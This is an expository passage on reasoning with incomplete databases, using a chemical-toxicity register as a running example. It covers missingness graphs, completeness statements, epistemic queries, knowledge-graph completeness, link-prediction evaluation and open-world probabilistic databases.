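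An algorithm can find one most compliant class in polynomial time by treating the choice as a minimum-cost network-flow problem, where each block sends one unit to one of its possible rows. It can also list all such classes with a limited wait between one and the next, though counting them is #P-complete. A follow-up, *Databases with Missing Values that are Governed by Missingness Mechanisms* (Bertossi and Toumani, 2026), shows that finding the most probable class is much harder, because even computing the probability of one given class is #P-complete.

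The faster method can exclude the true answer. In the example, the preferred answers are 4 and 5, but there is a 53% chance that the total is something else. Three missing values will often depart from the expected proportions by chance, so a world that matches those proportions closely may not be the real one.

### The same data can fit different mechanisms

The main weakness of the approach is that somebody has to supply the graph. Both papers assume that it is given and that the data conform to it. The register shows how much depends on this assumption. It has 100 toxic results, 720 harmless ones and 180 compounds with no result, and several explanations fit those counts equally well:

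| Explanation for the 180 gaps | Toxic compounds among them | Toxic compounds in total |
|---|---|---|
| Staff skipped only harmless results | 0 | 100 |
| A printer lost results at random | about 22 | about 122 |
| Staff withheld half of the toxic results and lost a tenth of the harmless ones | 100 | 200 |
| Staff lost only toxic results | 180 | 280 |

A larger register with the same proportions would not help to choose between them. *Recoverability of Joint Distribution from Missing Data* (Tian, 2016) makes the general point that when values are missing not at random, even infinite data may not be enough to estimate how common each value is.

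If an expert draws the arrows in the graph, the weights in the blocks can sometimes be estimated from the data. Bertossi and Toumani show that this is possible when values are missing completely at random or missing at random. When a gap depends on the missing value, estimation works only in some cases, and they doubt that anyone can characterise those cases. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, identify conditions under which estimates are guaranteed to approach the truth as the data grow, including for some data that are missing not at random. They also derive tests that can detect conflicts between a graph and the data. A graph that passes may still be wrong, so the expert needs a reason for each arrow included or left out.

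The surest way to settle the matter is to collect some of the missing values. The physicians who reread the hospital charts learned the recall of the codes this way. The company could test a random 50 of the 180 compounds. If 28 turn out to be toxic, the printer did not cause the missing values.

### Estimating how many rows are missing

A missingness graph helps with D but not with C, because only a row with a blank can become a block. For rows that nobody has entered, the overlap between independent sources can help estimate how many are missing. Chung, Mortensen and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the Impact of Unknown Unknowns on Aggregate Query Results*, borrow this idea from ecologists, who estimate the number of species in a forest from how often they see the same ones again. The larger the share of items that appear in only one source, the more items are probably still missing.

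Suppose the company combines several laboratories' lists of toxic compounds. They contain n = 100 entries for c = 60 different compounds, and f = 30 of the compounds appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage, the chance that a new entry would name a compound already seen, is:

coverage = 1 − f/n = 1 − 30/100 = 0.7

If every toxic compound is equally likely to get onto a list, the estimated total is c / coverage = 60 / 0.7, or about 86. The combined list is missing about 26 toxic compounds, so its recall is about 0.7. With p = 0.2, the first formula in this section gives a 7% probability that a compound absent from every list is toxic. This probability is the same for every absent compound, because the estimate doesn't identify which of them are toxic.

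In practice some items are much better known than others. The estimator that Chung and colleagues use, called Chao92, adds a term for this:

estimated total = c / coverage + γ² · n(1 − coverage) / coverage

Here γ measures how unequal the chances of being listed are, and it is 0 when they are all the same.

Their main example is the number of people who work in the US technology industry. They paid online workers to name technology companies and give their staff numbers, then added up the answers. The total was too low because it left out every company that nobody had named. A simple correction multiplies the estimated number of missing companies by the average size of the known ones. This is inaccurate because people are more likely to name large, well-known companies such as Google, so the missing ones tend to be small. Here whole rows are missing not at random, and the usual statistical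 remedies don't work because they rely on the other values in the row.

Chung and colleagues tried two corrections. One uses the average size of the companies that appear only once, since these are probably more like the missing ones. The other divides companies into size groups and estimates each group separately. In this example, they could get an almost perfect total after only 350 answers.

The same caution applies to a query for the largest value. SQL's MAX returns the largest value in the table, but the system reports the largest observed value only if it estimates that no items are missing from the group with the highest values.

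These estimates require many independent sources with enough overlap. If several laboratories copied their lists from one handbook, the repeated names would make the combined list look nearly complete. The method also cannot predict extremely rare items, which in a safety register could include the compound that matters most.

### What texts leave out

People also leave facts out because everyone knows them. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme pointed out in 2013 that writers rarely state common facts but dwell on unusual ones, a pattern known as reporting bias. A writer has little reason to mention that a banana is yellow, but may well mention that one is green.

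*The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colours mentioned for objects in texts with the colours people gave when asked. On all but one measure, the texts matched people's answers less well for objects with one typical colour, where the answer is most obvious, than for objects that come in several.

In the formula, such facts have a high p and a low r. Suppose we are 99% sure that a surgeon washed their hands before an operation, but only one report in a hundred mentions handwashing when it happens. If the report doesn't mention it, the probability is still about 99%, but the closed-world assumption sets it to zero. The register could have the same problem with a well-known poison that nobody tested because every chemist already knew it was toxic.

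Language models can inherit reporting bias from the text they learn from. Earlier studies found that smaller models such as GPT-2 amplified it. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked larger models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. To do so, a model must do more than count how often words occur together.

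Colour is an easy case, however. Telling likely events from unlikely ones is harder, and *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) says that models of that time only partly overcame the bias in this task. It also notes that training on images as well as text helped with visual facts. People have the same difficulty when words are their only source. For example, blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflect the gaps in what sighted people say.

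## Stating which parts of the data are complete

The estimates in the previous section turn an absent record into a probability, but sometimes people know that part of the data is complete. They can express this in a completeness statement, which declares that the data contain every true fact of a stated kind. For example, a laboratory manager may be sure that the register contains every liver-test result since 2020, but not know whether it is complete for older tests or tests on other organs. A completeness statement can cover only the liver tests since 2020, whereas the closed-world assumption would treat all of the data as complete and the open-world assumption would treat none of it that way.

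The idea dates from the 1980s. Motro's *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing* illustrated it with a music database that might contain every recording on the CBS label but could not contain every composer who ever lived. A query for CBS recordings of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony then has a complete answer. If that answer is empty, the system can report that no such recording exists, not just that it found none. Motro stored the declarations of completeness as extra rows in the tables, with "CBS" in the label column and asterisks for "any value", so that ordinary query operations would carry them into the result. *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of a Theory for Locally Closed Databases*, by Denecker, Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues, calls declarations that close part of an otherwise open database "local closed-world assumptions".

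### What a statement about liver tests makes certain

Suppose the Test table now covers several organs and gives the year of each test:

| compound | organ | year | result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | liver | 2021 | toxic |
| B | liver | 2022 | non-toxic |
| D | liver | 2023 | |

In the notation of *Query-driven Data Completeness Management*, the manager's statement is:

Compl(Test(x, liver, y, r); y ≥ 2020)

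The statement that liver-test data are complete from 2020 onward is true if every liver-test row from that period in the ideal database Dⁱ is also in the available database Dᵃ. The closed-world assumption amounts to declaring every table complete, without conditions.

C still has no row. To find out whether C has a toxic liver result from 2020 or later, the chemist can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that such a result exists.
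2. By the manager's statement, the register would contain it.
3. The register does not contain it.
4. Therefore no such result exists.

This "no" is certain if the statement is true. For a liver test from 2015 or a heart test from 2022, step 2 fails, because the statement does not cover those rows:

| Question about C | Could a missing row change the answer? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a toxic liver result from 2020 or later? | no | certainly not |
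| Is there a toxic liver result from any year? | yes, an older liver test | unknown |
| Is there a toxic result for any organ from 2020 or later? | yes, a heart test, for example | unknown |
| Does C damage the liver? | the statement covers test results, not effects on the liver | unknown |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. The manager has vouched for the records, but nobody has tested C. To rule out liver damage from C, the manager would have to declare that every compound that damages the liver has a toxic result in the register, which nobody could know without testing all the compounds.

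The middle column of the table uses an informal version of a test from Levy's *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases* (1996). Levy proved that deciding whether a query's answer is complete is the same problem as deciding whether inserting certain rows could change it. Here, those are the rows that the manager's statement allows to be missing. Adding heart tests or old liver tests doesn't change the list of compounds without a toxic liver result since 2020. But adding the row (C, liver, 2015, toxic) would remove C from the list of compounds that have never had a toxic liver result.

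People have to word these statements carefully, because D's blank cell can mean different things. If the manager means that every result is in the register, the laboratory has no result for D yet. If the manager means only that every test has a row, the laboratory may have a result for D that nobody has entered. In the thesis's school database, some courses never give grades, so blank grades need Codd's two marks to separate missing values from inapplicable ones.

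A list can be missing names even if every name on it is correct. If the Compound table lacks compound E, the query for compounds without a toxic liver result since 2020 cannot return it, even if the manager has declared the test data complete. A query with negation therefore needs one completeness statement to ensure that the names it returns are correct and another to ensure that none are missing.

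A query that combines several kinds of fact needs a completeness statement for each kind. The thesis uses DBpedia, a collection of facts extracted from Wikipedia, and a query for films that Quentin Tarantino both directed and acted in. To check the query, one takes an arbitrary film that truly belongs in the answer, lists the facts that put it there, and looks for a statement that covers each fact. A statement that DBpedia has all the films Tarantino directed doesn't cover his acting, so it cannot guarantee that the answer is complete. In May 2013, DBpedia lacked the entry for Tarantino's role in *Reservoir Dogs*. The film site IMDb marked its cast list for that film as verified complete, which is the kind of statement the query needed for acting.

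### "Not known to be toxic" and "known not to be toxic"

A completeness statement changes what people can conclude from the data. Users can instead change the query to show whether they are asking about the world or the records. Hector Levesque argued in the early 1980s that query languages need an operator for "known", usually written K, and Reiter later argued the same for databases, as Mehdi, Rudolph and Grimm recount in *Epistemic Querying of OWL Knowledge Bases*.

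A statement is known if it is true in every possible world. The compounds known to be toxic are therefore the certain answers to the query for toxic compounds. The position of "not" now matters:

- ¬K toxic(x): x is not known to be toxic. At least one possible world has x non-toxic.
- K ¬toxic(x): x is known not to be toxic. Every possible world has x non-toxic.

For the original register, read with an open world and the rule that each compound has only one result, this gives:

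| compound | known to be toxic | not known to be toxic | known not to be toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | no | yes | yes |
| C | no | yes | no |
| D | no | yes | no |

The chemist's original query returns B, C and D, the compounds not known to be toxic. The chemist wants to know what is safe to handle and reads all three as known to be non-toxic, but only B is.

The two lists are the same wherever the data are complete, as with the company's stock list. A completeness statement allows someone to infer "known not to be true" from "not known to be true".

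The operator also helps with the mixture of C and D, in which at least one compound had to be toxic. With K, we can ask whether it is known that at least one of them is toxic, which is true, or whether a particular one is known to be toxic, which is false. In a language without K, both questions have to be written the same way.

### One query under three web standards

Data on the web often pass through tools that treat missing facts differently. RDF, the standard format for such data, has several companion languages. OWL is used to write definitions and rules, from which a program called a reasoner derives further facts. SPARQL is used to query data, and SHACL is used to check that data have the required form.

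Suppose the company publishes the original register in RDF. It puts A, B, C and D in a class called Compound, A also in a class called Toxic, and B also in one called NonToxic. RDF has no nulls, so D, like C, simply has no entry in either class. The company adds an OWL rule that nothing can be both toxic and non-toxic. The request for compounds that are not toxic now gives different results:

| Language | Request | Result | What the result means |
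|---|---|---|---|
| OWL | members of Compound that are not members of Toxic | B | known not to be toxic |
| SPARQL | compounds for which an entry in Toxic does NOT EXIST | B, C, D | not known to be toxic |
| SHACL | check that no compound is in Toxic | A fails; B, C and D pass | not known to be toxic |

An OWL reasoner returns only what it can prove. SPARQL's NOT EXISTS and SHACL's checks look for a match in the data they are given, and treat a failed search as a "no". A developer who has read that web data follow the open-world assumption could easily expect NOT EXISTS to follow it too, as OWL does.

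An OWL query can return too little, since even B would drop out of the result without the rule that nothing can be both toxic and non-toxic. Mehdi and colleagues give a similar example with one white wine, a Riesling from an Australian region. A plain OWL query for white wines that are not from a French region returns nothing, because no rule prevents a wine from belonging to both an Australian and a French region, while a query for white wines not known to be French returns the Riesling.

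OWL has no "known" operator, so Mehdi and colleagues built a program that adds one to queries. It first uses an ordinary reasoner to list everything provably toxic, which is only A in the register. It then replaces "known to be toxic" with that list and runs the rest of the query. The method assumes that different names stand for different things, which OWL does not do by default.

The difference matters just as much for rules about what the data must contain. If the company writes in OWL that every compound is toxic or non-toxic, the reasoner accepts C and concludes that it is one or the other. If the company writes the same requirement in SHACL, the check reports C and D as errors, because neither has an entry in either class. The closed reading is the right one for finding gaps, because the company is asking about its own records.

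### Knowledge graphs and the partial-completeness rule

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a subject, a property and a value, such as "Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw". Wikidata, a volunteer-edited knowledge graph, held 1.2 billion such statements in 2023, according to the survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023). Only about 20,600 of them explicitly record that a property has no value, for example that Angela Merkel has no children. These entries serve as strong negation, but there are far too few to answer most negative questions.

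Measurements from the survey show how little an absence usually means:

| Comparison | Share |
|---|---|
| People in Wikidata with a full list of children, out of 86,200 whose number of children a program found in text | 2.65% |
| Statements extracted from English Wikipedia that DBpedia contains in full | 18% |
| Statements from science texts that a knowledge graph contains, across five graphs | 0.1% to 23.2% |
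| Things people associate with everyday concepts that collections of common-sense facts contain | typically 5% to 13% |

These figures are from 2023 or earlier, and Wikidata's coverage has been rising. They also depend on what coverage is measured against. For example, DBpedia's vocabulary cannot express 42% of the statements from Wikipedia. Still, if recall is 18%, then by the formula in the previous section, a fact's absence lowers the odds that it is true by only 18%.

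Nobody can write completeness statements by hand for a billion facts, so researchers use a rule of thumb called the partial-completeness rule. They assume that if a graph lists at least one value of a property for a subject, it lists them all, but they make no assumption if it lists none. Razniewski and colleagues trace the rule to AMIE, a program from 2013 that looks for patterns in knowledge graphs, and to a 2014 paper by Dong and colleagues on combining facts from many sources.

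AMIE might find the pattern that people live where their spouses live, and it must then estimate how often the pattern is wrong. If the pattern predicts that someone lives in Paris and the graph lists only Rome, AMIE counts the prediction as false. If the graph lists no residence for that person, AMIE counts the prediction as neither true nor false. Under the closed-world assumption, the prediction would be false in both cases.

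The rule works well for properties that everyone has and that take one or a few values, such as birthplace. It also helps with some longer lists. Stephen Hawking's entry includes several awards but no Nobel Prize, so the rule correctly implies that he never won one. The rule doesn't apply to his hobbies, because none are listed. In one evaluation, applying the rule raised the accuracy of automatically generated negative statements by 27%.

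The rule fails when people record a few values and stop. The survey's own sample entry for Marie Curie lists the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Franklin Medal, so the rule implies that she won nothing else, but she won 37 awards, including the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The entry also lists only Polish citizenship, although she held Russian and French citizenship too. The rule would be dangerous in the compound register for the same reason. Laboratories often test one organ at a time, and a result showing that compound A is toxic to the liver is no evidence that it is harmless to the heart.

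Other clues can show where the rule applies. A list of values is more likely to be complete if it has stopped growing, or if its subject is famous enough to have a long Wikipedia page. One system learned from human-checked examples how to combine such clues to predict completeness. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90% to 100% on nine of the ten properties tested. The exception was spouses. A count is better evidence when one is available. If a text gives the number of Curie's awards as 37, a list of two is incomplete.

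### How closed-world scoring penalises correct predictions

Researchers also train models to fill the gaps in knowledge graphs. To test such a model, they hide some of the recorded facts, have the model rank all possible answers to a query, and check where the hidden facts rank. A common score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/rank, so a hidden fact in first place scores 1 and one in fifth place scores 0.2. The test leaves other recorded answers out of the ranking but assumes that unrecorded answers are false, so a true answer that is missing from the data can push a hidden fact down and lower the model's score.

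*Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (Yang, Lin and Zhang, 2022) shows the effect on a query about the sports at the 1956 Summer Olympics. The two hidden answers, swimming and sailing, both ranked fifth, which gave the model a score of 20%. Water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping ranked above them, and all four were part of those Games but missing from the graph. Yang and colleagues checked the model's first 30 predictions, found six missing sports and added them to the correct answers. This raised the score to 82% without any change to the model.

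They also derived an approximate formula for the expected score. Let N be the number of true answers to a query, β the share of them that the graph lacks, and ℓ the share that the model recognises as true:

score ≈ (ln ℓ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577) / (β(N + 1))

For a query with 43 true answers, 35% of them unrecorded, a perfect model ranks all 43 at the top in no particular order. Each recorded answer is therefore ranked against about 15 unrecorded ones, and the model scores only 0.22 under the formula. A model that recognises 70% of the answers scores 0.19, so a large improvement barely changes the score.

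Models with similar scores can then end up in the wrong order. With the same numbers, if one model recognises 70% of the answers and the other 75%, it takes at least 1,140 test queries to keep the chance of a wrong order below 5%. If the second model recognises 71%, it takes 28,500.

To test this on data with no gaps, Yang and colleagues generated an artificial family tree with 192,532 facts and trained 18 versions of four kinds of model. They then scored the models on all the test facts and again after removing some at random. With a quarter of the facts missing, some models scored lower than models they had beaten on the full data. Real gaps are rarely random, which can make the scores more misleading. If earlier models of one kind helped fill in a graph, the facts still missing are those that such models tend not to predict. The score then favours that kind of model, and adding more test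 queries will not correct the bias.

Yang and colleagues suggest adding scores that depend less on the top few places. A more direct remedy is to find out whether the unrecorded predictions are true. *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (2020) describes a test that treats such predictions as unknown until people label them. Because labelling is expensive, the test covers only predictions made with at least 80% confidence.

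### Who vouches for the statement, and for how long

A completeness statement can become false without anyone editing it. If the laboratory finishes a liver test on Monday and enters the result on Friday, the manager's statement that all liver test results are recorded is false until Friday. A chemist who runs the query on Wednesday may get a wrong "no" that is marked as certain. This is arguably worse than an ordinary closed-world error, because the chemist has a reason to trust the answer.

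Inferred negative facts go out of date in the same way. Razniewski and colleagues give the example "Leonardo DiCaprio has never won an Oscar", which was true and interesting until 2016. They have also stopped using real incomplete entries as examples, because readers kept completing them.

One remedy is to date the statement. "Nobel Prize winners are complete until 2023" doesn't cover 2024. Whether to assume the data is still complete after the stated date depends on the subject. If a list of Einstein's publications was complete in 2018, it probably still is, but a list of books about Einstein probably isn't. For the register, the manager could state that the test records are complete up to the end of last month and make no claim about newer tests.

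Someone still has to state which parts of the data are complete, and the people who enter the data are usually best placed to do so. *Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment* (Darari, Razniewski and colleagues, 2016) presents COOL-WD, a tool for attaching completeness statements to Wikidata and checking whether a query's answer is complete. For OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, the thesis proposes a game in which players earn points for correct statements and for disproving other people's, and lose points for wrong ones. According to the thesis, maintaining the statements and agreeing on what they mean are more serious problems than the computation, and formal methods alone cannot solve them.

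For organisations with fixed procedures, the thesis proposes checking the procedure, which is stronger evidence of completeness than someone's word. It distinguishes steps that change the world from steps that copy those changes into the database. A school secretary, for example, either signs enrolment forms, which makes new enrolments valid, or records all the signed forms that are not yet in the system. The enrolment data are complete if the secretary's last step was recording, but may be incomplete if it was signing. More generally, an answer is guaranteed to be complete if a later copying step covers every change that could affect it. The laboratory could apply this to its liver tests by comparing the time of the last finished test with the time of the last upload. The guarantee holds only if people follow the procedure, so a result that someone sends by email and never uploads would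 still go unnoticed.

The outcome can be given separately for different parts of the answer. In the thesis's example, a query for the number of pupils at each school returns four schools, and an extra column marks the figures as complete for two and incomplete for the other two. Below them, a row of question marks stands for schools that may not have sent in any data.

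## Probabilities for facts a database does not list

A completeness statement either covers a fact or doesn't, but people often know something in between. Many large collections of facts come from programs that read web pages or scientific papers and can attach a probability to each fact they extract. A probabilistic database stores these probabilities with the facts, so it can represent uncertainty about what it lists. The standard model still makes the closed-world assumption, however, because it gives every unlisted fact a probability of exactly zero.

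### Computing the probability of an answer

Suppose the company has a program that searches published papers for toxic results. It finds two for compound A, one of them in a badly scanned table, and none for C:

| fact | probability |
|---|---|
| Toxic(A, liver) | 0.9 |
| Toxic(A, heart) | 0.2 |

The simplest kind of probabilistic database treats the listed facts as independent, so whether one is true has no bearing on the others. Two facts give four possible worlds:

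| facts that are true | probability of the world |
|---|---|
| both | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| liver only | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| heart only | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| neither | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |

The probability of a yes/no query is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which the answer is yes. The answer to "Does A have a toxic result?" is yes in the first three worlds, so the query's probability is 0.92.

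Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck (2016), in *Open-World Probabilistic Databases*, state the general rule. If p(f) is the probability of fact f, a world W has the probability:

P(W) = ∏ p(f) for the facts in W × ∏ (1 − p(f)) for the facts not in W

An unlisted fact has p(f) = 0, so the probability of any world in which C is toxic to the liver includes a factor of zero and is itself zero. C has no toxic result in any of the remaining worlds, so "C has no toxic result" has a probability of 1 in the database, higher than that of either result the program found.

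The model is still the usual starting point. *Scalable Uncertainty Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) calls it the foundational framework for uncertain facts in knowledge graphs, but notes that real facts often depend on each other. Bertossi and colleagues use a closely related block model to weight the completions of a row with a missingness graph.

### Unlikely and impossible facts get the same score

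Ceylan and colleagues show the effect on a small database about films. It gives a probability of 0.5 that Pitt was in *Mr. & Mrs. Smith*, 0.7 that Jolie was in it, and 0.8 that the two are a couple. The probability that they are a couple who acted in the same film is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28, since the database lists no other film for both. Here is that query beside four others:

| Query | Probability |
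|---|---|
| Pitt and Jolie are a couple who acted in the same film | 0.28 |
| Some couple acted in the same film | 0.28 |
| W. Smith and J. Smith are a couple who acted in the same film | 0 |
| Thornton and Aniston are a couple who acted in the same film | 0 |
| Somebody was in a film and was also not in it | 0 |

The second query should have a higher probability than the first, because any other couple would also make it true. The query about the two Smiths needs only one more fact, since the database already lists both of them in *Ali*, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The query about Thornton and Aniston needs three facts, and the database lists none of them. The last query contradicts itself, yet all three get a probability of zero.

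Giving unlisted facts a probability of zero matters because the programs that build these databases discard most of what they find. When Ceylan and colleagues examined NELL, a system that continuously extracts facts from the web, 99% of its stored facts had a probability above 0.91. The programs don't store facts whose probability is below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, a fact with an estimated probability of 0.85 is left out, and queries treat it as impossible.

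A database also cannot store a probability for every possible fact. In a world of 7 billion people, a table with the probability that each pair are siblings would take up 196 exabytes, which Ceylan and colleagues put at about a hundred times the storage Google was thought to have. Some facts will therefore always be missing from such a database, however long the program runs.

Zero probabilities also distort the scores of rules that a program learns from the data. For example, one rule gives a probability of 0.8 that a couple who acted in the same film are co-stars. When tested on two known pairs of co-stars, it predicts 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224 for Pitt and Jolie, but 0 for the Smiths because one fact is missing. The usual score multiplies the predictions together, so the rule scores zero however well it predicts other pairs.

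### Evidence cannot raise a probability of zero

Probabilities should change as evidence comes in. Suppose a new paper reports that C damages the liver, and such a report is 100 times as likely if C is toxic as if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that C is toxic by 100. If the probability was 1 in 1,000 beforehand, it rises to about 9%, and a second, independent report raises it to 91%. If the probability was zero, it stays at zero after any number of reports.

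NELL and similar systems nevertheless add new facts constantly. A fact's probability can go from zero to 0.95 in a day because the program read another page. Ceylan and colleagues call this an "impossible induction" for a Bayesian learner, since Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability from zero. Either the zero was not really a probability, or the system broke the rules of Bayesian updating when it changed it.

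If the database is only a summary, and the program's real estimates are in the part that scores new pages, the learning would be coherent. But the zeros would then be a by-product of limited storage rather than estimates, so a query should not multiply them with the probabilities of the listed facts.

### An interval instead of a zero

Ceylan and colleagues propose to let the unlisted facts have any probability from 0 up to a bound, λ. The journal version, *Open-world probabilistic databases* (2021), calls them open facts. An open probabilistic database consists of an ordinary one and a value for λ, and it works like this:

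1. List every open fact that the vocabulary allows, meaning every combination of a known relation with known things.
2. Give each one some probability between 0 and λ. The result is an ordinary probabilistic database, which they call a λ-completion.
3. Consider all the λ-completions, of which there are infinitely many.
4. Return the lowest and the highest probability that the query has in any of them.

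Suppose compound C has three possible toxic results, for the liver, the heart and the kidney. All three are open facts, and λ is 0.1. If each has probability 0, the probability of at least one toxic result is 0. If each has probability 0.1, the probability that none is true is 0.9³ = 0.729, so the probability of at least one toxic result is 1 − 0.729 = 0.271.

| Statement about C | Closed database | Open database, λ = 0.1 |
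|---|---|---|
| C has some toxic result | 0 | 0 to 0.271 |
| C has no toxic result | 1 | 0.729 to 1 |

In both rows, the closed-world answer is one end of the interval, and it is the more reassuring end for a chemist who wants to handle C. The interval shrinks to that answer when λ = 0 and runs from 0 to 1, the open-world "unknown", when λ = 1.

In the film database, the three queries that scored zero no longer all get the same result. With λ = 0.1 and the database's four films as the only films, the upper end is about 5.9% for the Smiths and 0.4% for Thornton and Aniston. It is still 0 for the self-contradictory query. Learning also makes sense again, because an open fact may have a positive probability before any evidence for it arrives.

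The choice of λ needs a reason. Ceylan and colleagues set it to the threshold below which the program discards facts, since any discarded fact must have scored lower. This argument covers only facts that the program scored, not results in papers it never read or tests that nobody has run. If one untested compound in five is toxic to the liver, a bound of 0.1 is too low and the interval can exclude the true probability. A high threshold can make the interval too wide to be useful. If a database keeps only facts above 0.9, λ has to be 0.9, and the interval for "C has some toxic result" runs from 0 to 0.999.

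The upper end also depends on the facts being independent. If C could be toxic to at most one of the three organs, the probabilities would add, and the chance of some toxic result could reach 0.3 instead of 0.271.

### Finding the two ends

Trying every λ-completion is impossible, but a query's lowest and highest probabilities can be found by checking only those that set each open fact's probability to 0 or λ. This works because, if the other probabilities stay fixed, the query's probability is a straight-line function of any one open fact's probability, so its extremes are at 0 and λ. C's three open facts give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 completions to check, but 30 open facts would give more than a billion.

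For a positive query, two assignments of probabilities to the open facts are enough to find the range. Adding a fact never removes an answer to such a query, so raising a fact's probability never lowers the query's. Setting every open fact to 0, as the closed database does, gives the lower end, and setting them all to λ gives the upper end. "C has no toxic result" is equally easy because it is the negation of a positive query, so its range can be found by subtracting that query's ends from 1. Other queries with negation can be much harder, because raising an open fact's probability may make one part of the query more likely and another less likely. For some queries that are quick to evaluate on a closed database, finding the upper end is NP-complete.

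The second evaluation would be impractical if it had to run on 196 exabytes of sibling data. Ceylan and colleagues avoid this by treating everything the database does not mention as interchangeable. Suppose a relation lists 100 of the company's 10,000 compounds as toxic, with various probabilities, and the query is whether any compound is toxic. The system handles those 100 one by one. For the other 9,900, it computes 1 − λ once and raises it to the power of 9,900.

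For many positive queries, the whole calculation takes time proportional to the number of listed facts, so opening the database adds almost no computation. The 2016 paper claimed this for every positive query that is tractable on a closed database, but *Open-world probabilistic databases* limits the claim to a narrower class. Some other positive queries are #P-hard whether the database is open or closed.

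### When the upper end is nearly 1

With λ = 0.1, the upper bound on the probability that at least one of the 9,900 compounds is toxic differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. The lower bound is nearly 0, so the interval is correct but too wide to be useful to the chemist.

Friedman and Van den Broeck (2019), in *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases*, found that this is typical. The upper end comes from giving every missing fact the highest allowed probability at once. In a table of scientists, for example, every unlisted person gets a substantial chance of being a scientist, although fewer than 1% of people are.

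Their remedy is to add what people know about averages. A constraint sets a limit on the mean probability of the facts in a relation, which requires no information about any particular person. They tried it on a vocabulary of 500 people, with relations for living in Los Angeles, living in Springfield and being a scientist. The database had a known probability for each person in at most one of the relations. The constraints limited the averages to 50%, 0.5% and 5%, and the upper ends came out as follows:

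| Query | Closed | Open | Open with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some scientist lives in Los Angeles | 0 | 1 − 10⁻²⁹⁰ | 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Some scientist lives in Springfield | 0 | 1 − 10⁻¹⁹¹ | 0.96 |

The improvement for Springfield is large, but the upper bound of 0.96 is still high. If each of the 500 people had the average chance of living there and the average chance of being a scientist, and the two were independent, the probability would be only about 0.12. The upper bound is much higher because the constraint fixes the total probability but not how it is divided among people, so the bound allows for the greatest possible overlap between scientists and Springfield residents.

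In the register, such a constraint helps with queries over many open facts but not with queries over only a few. Suppose there are 1,000 open facts about toxic results, λ is 0.1, and industry statistics show that on average at most 0.1% of such facts are true. The probabilities of these facts can then add up to at most 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which is enough to give ten facts a probability of 0.1 and the rest 0. The upper bound on the probability that at least one of the facts is true falls from almost exactly 1 to 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. For C alone, the interval still runs from 0 to 0.271, because its three open facts can all have a probability of 0.1 without exceeding the limit.

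Constraints also make the upper end harder to compute, because the system must choose which facts get the limited probability. Friedman and Van den Broeck give a fast method for one class of positive queries. They also give a positive query that is easy to evaluate on a closed or an open database but becomes NP-hard with a single constraint.

For positive queries that use each relation only once, the upper end of the query's probability can be approximated. The method starts from the closed database, repeatedly adds whichever open fact raises the query's probability most, and stops when the total runs out. It achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible increase. If the closed answer is 0 and the method reaches 0.3, the true upper end is between 0.3 and about 0.47. The higher figure is the more cautious estimate, since 0.3 may be too low.

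### Temperatures in two offices

An open probabilistic database still has a fixed list of things. The company can be unsure whether C is toxic, but if compound E is not in the vocabulary, no λ-completion contains a fact about it. The same is true of values. Grohe and Lindner (2019), in *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption*, illustrate this with a database of temperatures in their own offices, where the sensors are unreliable. In Grohe and Lindner (2022), *Independence in Infinite Probabilistic Databases*, the example has these readings, among others:

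| room | time | temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 4108 | 8:00 | 21.2 |
| 4108 | 14:00 | 22.2 |
| 4109 | 8:00 | 22.1 |
| 4109 | 14:00 | 22.4 |

If no possible reading in the database lies between 20.2 and 20.5 °C, a query asking whether the temperature was ever in that range has a probability of exactly 0. If all the possible readings for room 4108 are below those for room 4109, the statement that 4108 is always colder has a probability of exactly 1. Both results hold however uncertain the individual readings are. The database also gives the same probability, 0, to room 4108 being slightly above 23 °C and to it being above 35 °C.

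For measurements, Grohe and Lindner suggest replacing each reading with a normal distribution centred on it, for example with a variance of 0.1. If all four readings have that variance and their errors are independent, the chance that 4108 was between 20.2 and 20.5 °C at 8:00 is about 1.3%. The chance that 4108 was colder at both times is about 66%, because the two afternoon readings are 0.2 °C apart. A database with only the four recorded values would give 100%.

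New compounds need a different treatment because whole facts may be missing. We cannot assign the same probability λ to each of infinitely many open facts. The expected number of true facts is the sum of their probabilities, which would then be infinite, but every possible world must be a finite database. Grohe and Lindner proved that a probabilistic database with a countably infinite list of independent facts exists if and only if the sum of their probabilities is finite.

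The probabilities therefore have to shrink along the list. Suppose the company numbers all the compounds it might one day hear of, and gives compound i a probability of 0.1/2ⁱ of being both relevant and toxic. These probabilities add up to 0.1, and the probability that at least one such compound exists is about 9.7%. If no new fact turns out to be true, the listed facts keep their old probabilities, so allowing for unlisted facts doesn't distort what the database already contains. The terms of the series can also serve as upper bounds instead of fixed values, which gives intervals again.

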